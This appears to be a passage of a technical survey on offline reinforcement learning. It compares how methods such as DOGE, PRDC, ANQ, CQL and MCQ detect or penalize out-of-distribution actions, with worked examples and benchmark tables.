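| Dataset | Best detector | No density penalty | VAE | Normalizing flow | Diffusion | Neural ODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
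| HalfCheetah | VAE | 63.7 / 104.0 | 89.9 / 106.0 | 86.0 / 104.6 | 85.7 / 103.0 | 80.3 / 104.8 |
| Hopper | Normalizing flow | 4.8 / 95.2 | 2.3 / 113.0 | 10.0 / 95.5 | 14.1 / 113.0 | 5.1 / 112.9 |
| Walker2d | Normalizing flow | 3.2 / 116.0 | 8.2 / 117.0 | 10.1 / 118.0 | 5.2 / 117.0 | 3.4 / 49.2 |

Tumay and colleagues conclude that better detection generally gives better policies, with Hopper as an exception. The best detector had the highest score on HalfCheetah and Walker2d with both algorithms, but with MOBILE it led by only about one point, on three runs per method. On HalfCheetah with MBPO, having some penalty mattered much more than having the most accurate one. The diffusion model, which had the lowest AUROC, raised the score by 22 points there, compared with 26 for the best detector.

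With MOBILE on Hopper, the diffusion model scored far higher than the best detector. Tumay and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model's very low likelihoods kept the penalty near its maximum, which made the policy more cautious. Such a penalty barely distinguishes familiar transitions from unfamiliar ones, but it makes simulated experience less attractive than logged experience. The result may also be partly due to chance. The normalizing flow's score was 95.5 ± 29.8, consistent with two runs near 113 and one near 61.

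Classification accuracy in the detection tests also depended heavily on the threshold. The kernel estimate had a high AUROC but classified little better than chance, because its threshold was too conservative. The neural ODE's threshold should have accepted 99% of familiar samples but accepted only about half. These samples came from only five trajectories, and samples from the same trajectory resemble each other, so a few unusual trajectories could have caused many of the false alarms.

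Tumay and colleagues' diffusion detector did much worse than DOSER's. It used an approximate likelihood bound, and they found that the noise it predicted looked almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. This is consistent with Chae and colleagues' finding that the diffusion bound performed poorly. DOSER instead measures how well the network recovers each action, and on a mixture of four Gaussians its error correlated at 0.97 with the true negative log-density. The two methods also differ in what they score and in their test data, so the choice of score may not explain the whole performance gap.

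Tumay and colleagues also used records from 379 patients to train policies that gradually reduce a heart pump's support, and tested the policies in a learned simulator. The neural ODE was the best detector and gave the highest reward among the GORMPO variants, but the normalizing flow did better on the score for reducing support. The VAE and diffusion penalties stayed at zero throughout training, whereas on Hopper the same kind of diffusion model, also with a 1st-percentile threshold, penalized almost everything.

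GORMPO also has a guarantee that its policy gets worse at most in proportion to the error in the estimated log-density. The guarantee assumes that this error is bounded for every possible next state and action, an assumption Tumay and colleagues acknowledge they cannot verify. No finite estimate can meet it where the true density is zero, because the true log-density is minus infinity. The proof only requires the estimated penalty to be close to the correct one, which is a weaker condition because the penalty has a maximum. But if the density model wrongly classifies an unsupported transition as supported, the penalty can still be too small by as much as $\lambda$.

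## Scoring an action by its distance from the data

A detector can also measure how far an action is from the logged actions, which doesn't require fitting a behavior model. The designer still has to choose which logged actions to measure from and how to treat actions logged in slightly different states.

The first choice matters a great deal for the drivers who steer to −1 or +1. If we again treat each cluster as a single point, the distances are:

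| Action | Average distance to the logged actions | Distance to the nearest logged action |
|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, which the drivers took | 1 | 0 |
| 0, which hits the obstacle | 1 | 1 |
| 2, a sharper turn than any in the log | 2 | 1 |

Nearest-neighbor distance again separates the crash from the logged actions. Average distance gives the crash and both logged actions the same score, and it increases only for actions outside the range of the data.

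### DOGE's learned distance

Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, introduced DOGE, which trains a network $g$ to output a distance. For each logged pair $(s,a)$, it draws random actions $\hat a$ and minimizes

$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal B,\;\hat a\sim\text{uniform}}\Bigl[\bigl(\|a-\hat a\|-g(s,\hat a)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Training with squared error makes a network predict a mean, so the ideal $g$ is the average distance from $\hat a$ to the actions logged in state $s$, as Li and colleagues prove. DOGE's score is therefore the middle column of the table, which cannot be used to distinguish the crash from the logged actions.

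DOGE trains the actor to maximize the Q-value while keeping the average of $g(s,\pi(s))$ at or below a limit $G$, which is the average score of the logged actions. In the example, $G=1$, so the constraint allows exactly the commands from −1 to 1.

The untried action can even have a lower average distance than an action in the log. If 80% of drivers steer right, passing on the right scores 0.4, crashing scores 1.0 and passing on the left scores 1.6. In two dimensions, this can happen even when the logged actions are evenly split among the top, bottom, left and right of a circle of radius 1. Each of those actions scores 1.21, while the untried center scores 1.

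With continuous states, where the log usually has one action per state, $g$ has to average over similar states instead.

The choice of limit also affects performance. Li and colleagues replaced the average with various quantiles of the logged scores and found that a strict limit did more harm than a loose one. Over twelve running datasets, the performance scores total 516.2 for the 30% quantile, 747.9 for 70%, 715.5 for 90% and 605.7 for the largest logged score in the batch, compared with 768.6 for the default average.

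### Why the convex hull might be safe

Li and colleagues deliberately allow actions that lie between logged ones. They argue that critics are usually accurate inside the *convex hull* of the data, the set of all weighted averages of logged state-action pairs, because neural networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly. If so, a method that forbids all unlogged actions gives up useful ones unnecessarily.

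Their first evidence is a small task in which an agent moves between −10 and 10 in steps of up to 1 and earns more the closer it is to 10. They trained TD3 on several datasets of 200 transitions, each covering a different region, and compared its value estimates with the true values. Errors tended to be low inside the hull and just outside it. The error measure subtracts the lowest error in each state, so it shows which actions the critic overrates relative to others. These relative errors are what affect the policy's choice of action.

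They also give a theorem. Let $x$ be any state-action pair, $\hat x$ the nearest logged pair and $d$ the distance between them. Then

$$|Q_\theta(x)-Q_\theta(\hat x)|\le C\Bigl(\sqrt{\min(\|x\|,\|\hat x\|)}\,\sqrt d+2d\Bigr)$$

for some constant $C$. The theorem assumes an infinitely wide two-layer network and an infinitesimally small learning rate.

The same bound applies inside and outside the hull. The hull matters only because a point inside it cannot be further from the data than the data's diameter. A steering command of 1.1 is outside the hull but only 0.1 from a logged action, so its bound is tighter than the bound for a command of 0, which is inside the hull but causes a crash. The theorem therefore supports nearest-neighbor distance better than the average distance that DOGE learns.

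### When interpolation is unsafe

The bound also limits how much the *estimate* changes between two points, not its error. Suppose passing the obstacle on either side (actions −1 and +1) is worth 0.9 and hitting it (action 0) is worth 0. A smooth network that fits 0.9 at both −1 and +1 may well output 0.9 at 0. This satisfies the bound because the estimate doesn't change between the points, but the estimate at 0 is too high by 0.9.

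Interpolation is unsafe wherever the true value drops between logged actions or states. Obstacles and contact both cause such drops. For example, gripping the cup with a force between two logged forces may work, but a grip midway between two ways of holding it may miss the cup. Interpolation is safer when small changes in action have small effects and the logged actions on either side belong to the same maneuver. The random-walk task has both properties, because each step adds to the position and the reward varies smoothly.

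Li and colleagues checked the theorem on D4RL's medium datasets for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. They built artificial state-action pairs inside and outside the hull, then compared each pair's Q-value with that of its nearest logged neighbor. The largest differences grew with distance, and pairs inside the hull had smaller differences than most pairs outside. This test also measures changes in the estimated Q-value rather than its error.

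### Crossing a gap in a maze

Li and colleagues' most direct test of generalization removes data from AntMaze. They cut two stretches of corridor out of the log, both on the way to the goal and together about a tenth of the data. They then trained each method on what remained:

| Dataset | CQL, full / cut | IQL, full / cut | DOGE, full / cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| medium-play | 65.2 / 10.7 | 70.4 / 10.2 | 80.6 / 33.2 |
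| medium-diverse | 54.0 / 8.5 | 74.6 / 7.6 | 77.6 / 40.2 |
| large-play | 18.8 / 0 | 43.5 / 1.0 | 48.2 / 22.4 |
| large-diverse | 31.6 / 0 | 45.6 / 5.2 | 36.4 / 14.6 |

DOGE lost about 55% of its total score, while CQL and IQL each lost about 90%. But DOGE's results varied widely between runs. Its medium-diverse score after the cut was 40.2 ± 32.9, so some runs must have done much worse than the average.

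The cuts create unfamiliar states rather than unfamiliar actions in familiar states. Interpolation also works well across them, because the ant can cross a missing stretch of corridor by walking much as it did on either side. The experiment shows that strict methods can fail at an easy gap, but not that a looser method would detect a dangerous one.

### Training the critic inside the hull

DOGE leaves the critic's interpolation to chance. Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood*, train the critic on unlogged actions directly. Their method, SQOG, treats the hull and a margin around it as the region where generalization is safe. Inside this region, the critic's target depends on whether the action is in the log:

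$$\text{target}(s,a)=\begin{cases}r+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}\bigl[Q(s',a')\bigr] & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is in the log}\\[2pt] Q(s,a_{\text{near}}) & \text{if it is not}\end{cases}$$

where $a_{\text{near}}$ is a logged action within a distance $\delta$ of $a$. If the log contains a motor command of 0.500 with value 0.8, the critic learns a value of about 0.8 for 0.501 as well. The main aim is to correct values that other methods push too low. Yao and colleagues report more accurate values than TD3+BC's, especially for unlogged actions in this region, and better D4RL results than earlier methods.

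They offer two "safety guarantees" for the region. The first is Li and colleagues' bound, extended to the margin. The second is that a continuous Q-network is uniformly continuous there, meaning that inputs close enough together always have similar values. But any continuous function has this property on any closed and bounded region, including the entire range of motor commands, so it gives no reason to trust the hull in particular.

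Yao and colleagues then argue that a neighbor's value is a suitable target. This is the weak step in their argument, because it applies the same continuity to the true Q-values, although they assumed it only for the network. The true value can change abruptly, for example when a slightly weaker grip drops the cup.

In the driving example, the limit $\delta$ does more than the hull to prevent mistakes. The action that causes the crash lies in the middle of the hull, but with $\delta=0.1$, no logged action is close enough to it to supply a target.

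### Borrowing actions from nearby states

Ran, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the nearest neighbor itself. Their method, PRDC, searches the whole log, not just the current state, and scores a pair by

$$d_\beta(s,a)=\min_{(\hat s,\hat a)\in\mathcal B}\sqrt{\beta^2\|s-\hat s\|^2+\|a-\hat a\|^2}$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much differences between states contribute to the distance. PRDC adds this distance to TD3's actor loss, which pulls the policy towards the action of the nearest logged pair.

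Suppose the drivers steered left (−1) in the current state and right (+1) in a state 0.2 away, and the policy currently outputs 0.3. The logged action in the current state is 1.3 away. With $\beta=2$, the state-action pair from the other state is 0.81 away, so PRDC pulls the policy to the right. With $\beta=10$, that pair is 2.1 away, so PRDC pulls the policy to the left.

PRDC approaches behavior cloning as $\beta$ grows, while any action in the log becomes acceptable in every state as $\beta$ shrinks to zero. On Hopper medium, Ran and colleagues found that values of 1, 2 and 5 worked well, but 0.1 and 1,000 did not.

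One test of borrowing actions uses a line of 102 cells, where the agent must walk right to reach the goal. In the hardest dataset, every logged action in an even-numbered cell goes left, and so do 99% of those in odd-numbered cells. PRDC learned to go right everywhere. TD3+BC went left on a similar dataset. BEAR's actions stayed near 0 even when left and right were equally common, another case of averaging two modes.

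Going right happens to be correct in every cell. If a step to the right from an even-numbered cell led into a pit, the log would be the same, because nobody took that step, and PRDC would still score it as close to the data. Borrowing an action from a nearby state is safe only if the action is also right in the current state, and the log may have no evidence about that.

Ran and colleagues also derive a bound on the difference in value between PRDC's action and any supported action, and this bound shrinks with the distance $d_\beta$. This can't be right when the behavior policy takes several actions of different value in the same state. A policy that always outputs a logged action has zero distance, so all the supported actions would have to be equally good. The result makes sense only if the behavior policy takes one action per state.

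The empirical results are stronger. On Hopper medium, PRDC's value estimates stayed much closer to its actual returns than plain TD3's did to its own. Ran and colleagues also tracked four other methods during the first 3,000 training steps and found that return rose as the distance from the data fell. Both trends could reflect progress in training, so the correlation doesn't establish that reducing the distance improves the policy.

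### What counts as close

A distance adds up differences that may be unrelated. Changing the robot arm's grip by 0.1 counts as the same distance as changing its shoulder command by 0.1, even though the first may drop the cup and the second may do nothing. The units also matter, as they do for densities, because switching joint angles from radians to degrees can change which logged pair is nearest.

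State differences can also outweigh action differences when the state has many dimensions. Two 10,000-pixel camera images that differ by 0.1 in every pixel are 10 apart, while two seven-joint commands can differ by at most 5.3. With $\beta=1$, the pixels almost always determine the nearest neighbor. Ran and colleagues note that PRDC reduces to behavior cloning in this case, and they suggest measuring distance in a smaller, learned representation of the state. That representation then has to keep the differences that affect the outcome.

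A fixed distance also covers a smaller share of the action space when actions have more dimensions. If each motor accepts commands from −1 to 1, the actions within 0.5 of the center make up 50% of the action space with one motor and 0.13% with the six motors of HalfCheetah.

### Neighborhoods that adapt to the data

Mao and colleagues' neighborhood method, adaptive neighborhood-constrained Q-learning (ANQ), varies the radius of each neighborhood with the logged action's advantage $A(s,a)$:

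$$\text{radius}(s,a)=\epsilon\,e^{-\alpha A(s,a)}$$

With $\alpha=1$, an action with an advantage of 1 gets a radius of $0.37\epsilon$, and one with an advantage of −1 gets $2.7\epsilon$. Mao and colleagues reason that good data usually cluster narrowly and need little change, while bad actions need a wider search for something better. The drawback is that ANQ searches furthest where the log has the least evidence of success. In six dimensions, the larger neighborhood here has about 163,000 times the volume of the smaller one.

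ANQ trains a network $\mu$ to shift each logged action towards a higher Q-value:

$$\max_\mu\ \mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal B}\Bigl[Q\bigl(s,a+\mu(s,a)\bigr)-\lambda\,e^{\alpha A(s,a)}\,\|\mu(s,a)\|\Bigr]$$

It then applies IQL's expectile regression to the values of the shifted actions, and the critic trains on the resulting $V(s')$. BCQ perturbs actions in a similar way, but it samples them from a behavior model.

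In this objective, ANQ replaces the hard limit, the radius $\epsilon$, with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of distance, so the shift can grow as long as the critic's estimate rises faster than the penalty. Mao and colleagues found that as $\lambda$ decreased, Q-values rose and eventually diverged in some runs, while returns rose and then fell.

ANQ obtains its policy by training a network to imitate the shifted actions, weighted by advantage. The network outputs only one action per state, so if the shifted actions form two equally good clusters, it can output the midpoint between them, even though the Bellman target never used that action.

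### Do neighborhoods approximate the support?

Mao and colleagues prove that fixed-radius neighborhoods approximate the support without a behavior model. Suppose the log has $n$ independent actions from the behavior policy in one state. Let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $\epsilon/2$ needed to cover the support. If

$$n\ge\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{C_0\,(\epsilon/2)^d}$$

where $d$ is the number of action dimensions, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the *Hausdorff distance* between the neighborhoods and the support is at most $\epsilon$. In other words, no point of either set is more than $\epsilon$ from the other set. The constant $C_0$ comes from an assumption that the behavior policy gives enough probability to every small region around a supported action.

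Half of this conclusion holds for any sample size, because every permitted action is by definition within $\epsilon$ of a logged action, which is in the support. The large sample is needed for the other half, to ensure that the neighborhoods cover the whole support. Even then, the permitted set can still include unsupported actions, because the neighborhoods can completely fill a gap narrower than $2\epsilon$ between two supported regions.

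The required sample size grows quickly with dimension. In six dimensions, halving the radius multiplies the required size by at least $2^6=64$. If the behavior policy chooses commands uniformly between −1 and 1, then for $\epsilon=0.5$ and 95% confidence the theorem requires about 35 actions with one motor and at least 45 million with six. The largest of D4RL's running datasets have 2 million transitions across all states.

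(Fewer actions may be enough in practice, because the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and most behavior policies are more concentrated than this one.)

The larger problem is the assumption of many independent actions in one state. With continuous states, $n$ is usually 1, so the neighborhood is a single ball around one action.

Mao and colleagues also bound how much the states visited by a neighborhood policy can differ from those visited by a policy that uses only logged actions. The total variation distance between the two state distributions is at most $\gamma K\epsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$, where $K$ measures how strongly a change of action affects the next state. With $\gamma=0.99$, this is $49.5K\epsilon$. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only if $K\epsilon$ is below about 0.02.

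### Noisy logs, thin logs and overall scores

ANQ's experiments support the method better than the theorem does. Adaptive neighborhoods handled poor data better than fixed-radius ones on the mixtures of random and expert data where ANQ's lead grew as expert data became rarer. In other tests, adapting too strongly ($\alpha=20$) could reduce performance, perhaps because it made the training objective noisier.

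When transitions were randomly discarded from AntMaze logs to test learning from limited data, ANQ did better than IQL and SPOT at nearly every discard rate, and its advantage grew as less data remained. A fairly large neighborhood was important in these tests. Random discarding thins the log everywhere but usually leaves some data near each place, so it is a milder test than removing all the data from a stretch of corridor.

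Adding up the scores that each paper reports for its own method gives these totals, with SPOT for comparison:

| Method | Measure | Nine running datasets | Six AntMaze datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT | Estimated density | 773.0 | 359.6 |
| DOGE | Average distance to logged actions | 728.8 | 403.3 |
| PRDC | Distance to the nearest logged pair | 811.0 | 455.2 |
| ANQ | Shift away from a logged action | 808.2 | 441.6 |

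The two methods that measure distance from individual logged actions did better than DOGE on both groups. That agrees with the driving example, but the methods also differ in their critics, policies and tuning, so the choice of distance may not explain the result.

### Prediction error as a distance

Random network distillation measures novelty without choosing a distance formula. It starts with a network $\bar f$ whose weights are random and never change. A second network $f$ trains to reproduce the first one's outputs on the logged pairs, and its remaining error is the score:

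$$b(s,a)=\bigl\|f(s,a)-\bar f(s,a)\bigr\|^2$$

The outputs of $\bar f$ are arbitrary, but $f$ is trained to match them only on logged state-action pairs, so a large error suggests that a pair is unlike the logged ones. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) introduced SAC-RND, which subtracts a multiple of this error from the values that SAC uses in both the actor's objective and the Bellman target.

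Earlier work had found that the error did not separate familiar from unfamiliar actions well enough. Nikulin and colleagues instead blamed how the random network combined the state and action, which made it hard for the actor to find actions with a low error. They changed the network so that one input rescales and shifts the features computed from the other. With that change, their method, SAC-RND, performed about as well on D4RL as methods that use many critics.

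The score detects an out-of-distribution action only if the predictor fails to match the random network there. Suppose the random network's output in the driving example is $a+0.1a^2$ and the predictor can learn only straight lines. It fits both logged actions exactly with $a+0.1$. Its squared error is then 0.01 for the crash at 0 and 0.09 for a sharp turn of 2, although both are equally far from the nearest logged action. The better the predictor interpolates, the smaller its error in a gap between logged actions, and the harder it is to detect actions in that gap.

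## Lowering the value of unsupported actions

SAC-RND subtracts its novelty score from both the actor's objective and the Bellman target. The first subtraction changes which action the policy chooses in a state. The second also lowers the value of earlier actions that lead to that state, so the agent learns to avoid states where it would rely on unfamiliar actions.

Suppose the robot arm can approach the shelf from the left or the right. On the left, the critic gives the policy's next action a value of 0.95, but the action is unlike anything the operators did and gets a penalty of 0.2. On the right, the next action has a value of 0.85, is similar to the operators' actions and gets no penalty. If only the actor's objective includes the penalty, the Bellman targets for the two approaches are $0.99\times0.95=0.94$ and $0.99\times0.85=0.84$, so the arm goes left. If the targets also include the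 penalty, the left target drops to $0.99\times(0.95-0.2)=0.74$, and the arm goes right.

A limit on the actor also affects the targets, because it changes the next action used to compute them. But the limit does not correct the critic's estimate for that action.

### Penalizing the critic or only the actor

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches within a single framework, behavior regularized actor-critic (BRAC). In both versions, the actor maximizes the Q-value minus $\alpha D(\pi,\pi_\beta)$, where $D$ is a divergence between the learned policy and a cloned behavior policy. The *value penalty* version also subtracts it from the Bellman target:

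$$y = r+\gamma\Bigl(Q(s',a')-\alpha D\bigl(\pi(\cdot|s'),\pi_\beta(\cdot|s')\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The *policy regularization* version leaves this term out of the target. Under the value penalty, the penalties for small departures accumulate over later steps. If $\alpha D$ is 0.05 at every later step and $\gamma=0.99$, the total reduction in value is $0.05\times0.99/0.01=4.95$.

Wu and colleagues trained a policy partway for each of four simulated robots, then collected five datasets of a million transitions per robot with different amounts of noise. They tested four divergences: MMD, KL, and two that use a trained discriminator instead of a cloned policy (a dual form of KL and the Wasserstein distance). Averaging their returns over the five datasets gives these results, with the value penalty first and policy regularization second:

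| Robot | MMD | KL | KL, dual form | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,684 / 2,412 | 2,561 / 2,233 | 2,411 / 2,152 | 2,487 / 2,284 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,300 / 6,168 | 6,169 / 6,074 | 6,193 / 6,035 | 5,987 / 5,943 |
| Hopper | 2,036 / 1,902 | 2,389 / 2,040 | 1,908 / 1,790 | 1,957 / 1,983 |
| Walker2d | 3,090 / 2,857 | 3,096 / 2,860 | 3,147 / 2,877 | 2,795 / 2,689 |

The value penalty did better in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by at most 17%, but was slightly more sensitive to tuning. Each result comes from the best of 30 combinations of learning rate and penalty strength, chosen by running the policies in the simulator.

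No divergence was consistently best, which conflicts with the BEAR paper, where MMD often beat KL. Wu and colleagues warn that KL can look worse because researchers reuse settings tuned for MMD. They also briefly tried divergences designed to match only the support and saw no clear benefit. They suspect that noise in the behavior policy mostly increased the variety of states rather than the variety of actions within one state.

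### How CQL changes the values

BRAC's value penalty is the same for every action in a state, because it measures the whole policy's departure from the data. CQL instead changes the values of individual actions. It adds two terms to the critic's usual loss:

$$L=\alpha\Bigl(\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal B,\,a\sim\mu}\bigl[Q(s,a)\bigr]-\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal B}\bigl[Q(s,a)\bigr]\Bigr)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal B}\bigl[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\bigr]$$

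The last term is the ordinary Bellman loss. Minimizing the first term lowers the values of actions drawn from $\mu$, a distribution close to the current policy. The critic assigns these actions high values, so they include any whose values it overestimates. The second term has a minus sign, so minimizing the loss raises the values of logged actions. Without this term, CQL would lower the values even of actions that the data cover well.

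If a table stores the values and $\mu$ stays fixed, the minimum of this loss has a simple form:

$$Q(s,a)=y(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}-1\right)$$

CQL lowers the value of actions that the policy takes more often than the operators did, and raises the value of actions that it takes less often. It needs no explicit detector, behavior model or threshold, because the ratio of these two frequencies comes from training on actions sampled from the policy and from the log.

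Consider a state with two actions, a slow movement and a fast swing. The operators usually moved slowly, but the policy now prefers the swing. With $\alpha=0.1$:

| | Slow movement | Fast swing |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' probability | 90% | 10% |
| Policy's probability | 10% | 90% |
| Bellman target | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Value under CQL | 0.89 | 0.20 |

The slow movement now has the higher value. CQL has prevented a mistake if the target of 1.00 was an overestimate, but it has reversed a correct ranking if the target was correct. The penalty is the same size in both cases because it depends only on how often the operators and the policy take each action.

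The policy's average value falls from 0.98 to 0.27. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this kind of gap with the Pearson chi-squared divergence between the two policies,

$$\sum_a\frac{(\pi(a|s)-\pi_\beta(a|s))^2}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}$$

which is 7.1 here. Multiplying it by $\alpha=0.1$ gives the reduction of 0.71.

If the actor responded by copying the operators' 90–10 split, both ratios would become 1 and the penalty would disappear. The swing's value would return to 1.00, and the actor would have a reason to switch back. The version of CQL that Kumar and colleagues mainly use avoids waiting for the actor by letting $\mu$ follow the current Q-values. Its penalty is

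$$\alpha\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal B}\Bigl[\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_\beta}\bigl[Q(s,a)\bigr]\Bigr]$$

The first term is a smooth approximation of the maximum, so lowering it mainly affects the highest-rated actions. With the same targets and $\alpha$, the values settle at 0.84 for the slow movement and 0.65 for the swing.

With continuous actions, CQL has to estimate the sum by sampling, and the estimate becomes noisy when actions have many dimensions. The choice of which actions' values to lower can also greatly affect performance. A variant that draws the samples from the previous policy did better on human demonstrations of a simulated hand handling a pen (55.8 against 37.5) but far worse on a medium-sized AntMaze dataset (4.6 against 61.2).

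### What the lower bound covers

Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a large enough $\alpha$, CQL's estimate of the policy's average value in each logged state is no higher than the true value:

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\bigl[\hat Q(s,a)\bigr]\le V^\pi(s)$$

This applies when $\mu=\pi$. The penalty has to outweigh sampling error, so the required $\alpha$ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits to a state, and four times as many visits halve it. The required $\alpha$ also grows without limit as the policy approaches the logged policy, because the chi-squared divergence between them shrinks to zero and so does the penalty. Sampling error can then make the value estimate too high even for the operators' own behavior.

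The bound applies to the average value of the policy's actions, not to each action's value. In the example, CQL raises the slow movement's value above its Bellman target. Kumar and colleagues chose this bound because bounding every action's value would require lower values throughout.

A more awkward limitation is that the proof does not cover unsupported actions, because it assumes that every action has a positive probability in the log. If the log contained no fast swing, neither the Bellman loss nor the second CQL term would apply to it, and only the term that lowers its value would remain. In a table, the loss would have no minimum, and the swing's value would keep falling. With the smooth version, the value would fall more and more slowly but never stop. This does not cause overestimation, but the formula no longer determines how low the value goes. In a neural network, that depends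 on how the network generalizes and how long it trains. With continuous actions, nearly every action is absent from the log. Kumar and colleagues also extend the bound to linear models and, using the neural tangent kernel, to networks.

CQL's early results were much better than BRAC's. The scores that Kumar and colleagues report for sixteen D4RL running datasets total 1,166 for CQL, 311 for BRAC with the value penalty and 321 for BRAC with policy regularization. These totals leave out two Walker2d datasets for which the paper lists identical baseline scores, probably a copying error. On HalfCheetah expert data, CQL scored 104.8 and both versions of BRAC scored below 4. The value penalty's small advantage in the earlier tests did not carry over to the D4RL datasets. How a method lowers values evidently matters more than whether it penalizes the critic.

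But CQL has trouble when good actions are rare in the data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that CQL's performance on mixtures of random and expert data for Walker2d and HalfCheetah fell as the random share grew. A likely reason, given in *Know Your Boundaries* (2022), is that CQL's penalty depends on action frequencies even inside the support, so a penalty strong enough to exclude unsupported actions can all but force the policy to imitate the data. Lin and colleagues also saw success fall under strong CQL penalties.

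### Penalizing only outside the support

One remedy is to avoid penalizing supported actions. *Know Your Boundaries* proposes a penalty that, like OSC's, treats all actions above a density threshold the same.

Supported value regularization (SVR) applies the same idea to the critic, using its CVAE's estimate of the support. SVR averaged 91.4 on nine D4RL running datasets, compared with 77.6 for CQL, in the scores that Wang and colleagues collected. The difference was largest on Hopper medium, where SVR scored 103.5 and CQL 58.5. This suggests that a more selective penalty helps, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

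*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) analyzes a rule of this kind for training language models on human feedback. Supported actions get the ordinary Bellman target, and unsupported ones get the lowest possible value, $Q_{\min}$. In the robot arm task, $Q_{\min}$ is 0, so the fast swing would get a value of 0 and the slow movements would keep their value of 0.8. The paper proves that policy improvement with these values selects only supported actions. In practice, the result depends on how accurately the model estimates support. If it classifies a good grip that the operators occasionally used as unsupported, that grip also gets a value of 0.

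*Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (2024) lowers values only for actions far from the data and lets the network interpolate values for actions within or near the data. Like DOGE and SQOG, it relies on this interpolation, so it is unsafe where the true value drops between logged actions.

### Giving unlogged actions a milder target

Setting the swing's value to 0 is more than is necessary to stop the policy from choosing it. Its value only has to be lower than that of the best supported action. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, base their method, MCQ, on this idea. In its ideal form, a supported action gets the usual Bellman target and an unsupported action gets

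$$\max_{a'\in\text{support}}Q(s,a')-\delta$$

where $\delta$ is a small positive number. If the best slow movement is worth 0.8, the swing's value becomes just under 0.8. It may still be far too high, since the swing actually drops the cup, but it can no longer inflate a target that takes the maximum over actions.

The practical version doesn't check whether an action is supported. Lyu and colleagues point out that such a check would be unreliable, because a learned behavior model can itself produce unsupported actions. MCQ instead samples actions from the current policy and trains all of them towards a substitute target $y'$, the highest Q-value among ten actions drawn from a CVAE. The critic's loss is

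$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal B}\bigl[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\bigr]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal B,\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[(Q(s,a)-y')^2\bigr]$$

The first term also trains supported actions towards their ordinary targets, which limits the effect of the substitute. If a poor logged action has an ordinary target of 0.2 and a substitute of 0.8, and is equally common in both terms, then $\lambda=0.9$ gives it a value of 0.26.

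The practical version also leaves out $\delta$, because the best of ten samples is usually no better than the best supported action. The swing and the best slow movement can therefore have almost the same value, and a small error may make the policy choose the swing.

One of their theorems, headed "No erroneous overestimation will occur", limits how far the substitute target can exceed the best supported value. The limit is

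$$\bigl(1-(1-2\epsilon)^N\bigr)\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the total variation distance between the behavior model and the true behavior policy, and $N$ is the number of samples. With $\epsilon=0.01$, $N=10$, $r_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this is about 18. In the robot arm task, where no true value exceeds 1, such a limit rules out very little. In their experiments, however, Lyu and colleagues observed no overestimation.

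MCQ averaged 79.2 on fifteen running datasets, compared with 67.3 for CQL and 68.9 for IQL. The difference depended on the data:

| Dataset | SAC, no safeguard | CQL | MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random | 29.7 | 17.5 | 28.5 |
| Hopper random | 9.9 | 7.9 | 31.8 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 55.2 | 47.0 | 64.3 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 7.4 | 88.7 | 101.6 |
| HalfCheetah expert | −0.8 | 96.3 | 96.2 |

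On expert data, there is little to gain from being less conservative. On HalfCheetah random, plain SAC did better than either method, which fits the idea that strong penalties are costly when the data already cover many actions. (SAC's average on HalfCheetah medium is less informative, because its standard deviation across four runs was 27.8.)

Lyu and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ for each task. Settings from 0.7 to just under 1 generally worked well, but the Q-values collapsed at 0.5 and 0.3. A lower $\lambda$ gives more weight to the substitute target, which contains only the critic's own estimates and no reward. Too much weight on this target leaves the critic with little reward information to learn from.

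### Should every unsupported action lose value?

MCQ is still designed to keep the value of every unsupported action below that of the best supported one. That is a mistake if an untried action is better and the log contains enough information to show it.

*From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) creates this situation deliberately, using many related tasks with ten actions each. In each task, the behavior policy chooses uniformly among seven actions and never takes the other three. The split varies randomly between tasks, so the best action should be among the untried three about 30% of the time. An action's expected reward is a weighted sum of its features, with the same weights for all actions in a task. If the actions with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have expected rewards of 0.3 and 0.4, the untried action with features (1, 1) must have an expected reward of 0.7. Penalizing that action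 for being absent from the log would lower this estimate even though it follows from the rewards of the other two.

This inference is possible because the actions all share a known structure. For the drivers who steer around an obstacle, the same kind of reasoning would wrongly imply that steering straight ahead is safe. A selective method therefore needs some evidence about what an untried action would do.

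### How DOSER decides

DOSER gets this evidence from a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. After its diffusion-based detector flags an action, DOSER takes these steps:

1. It draws ten actions from the behavior model and selects the one with the highest Q-value, $a^*$.
2. It predicts the next state for both the flagged action and $a^*$.
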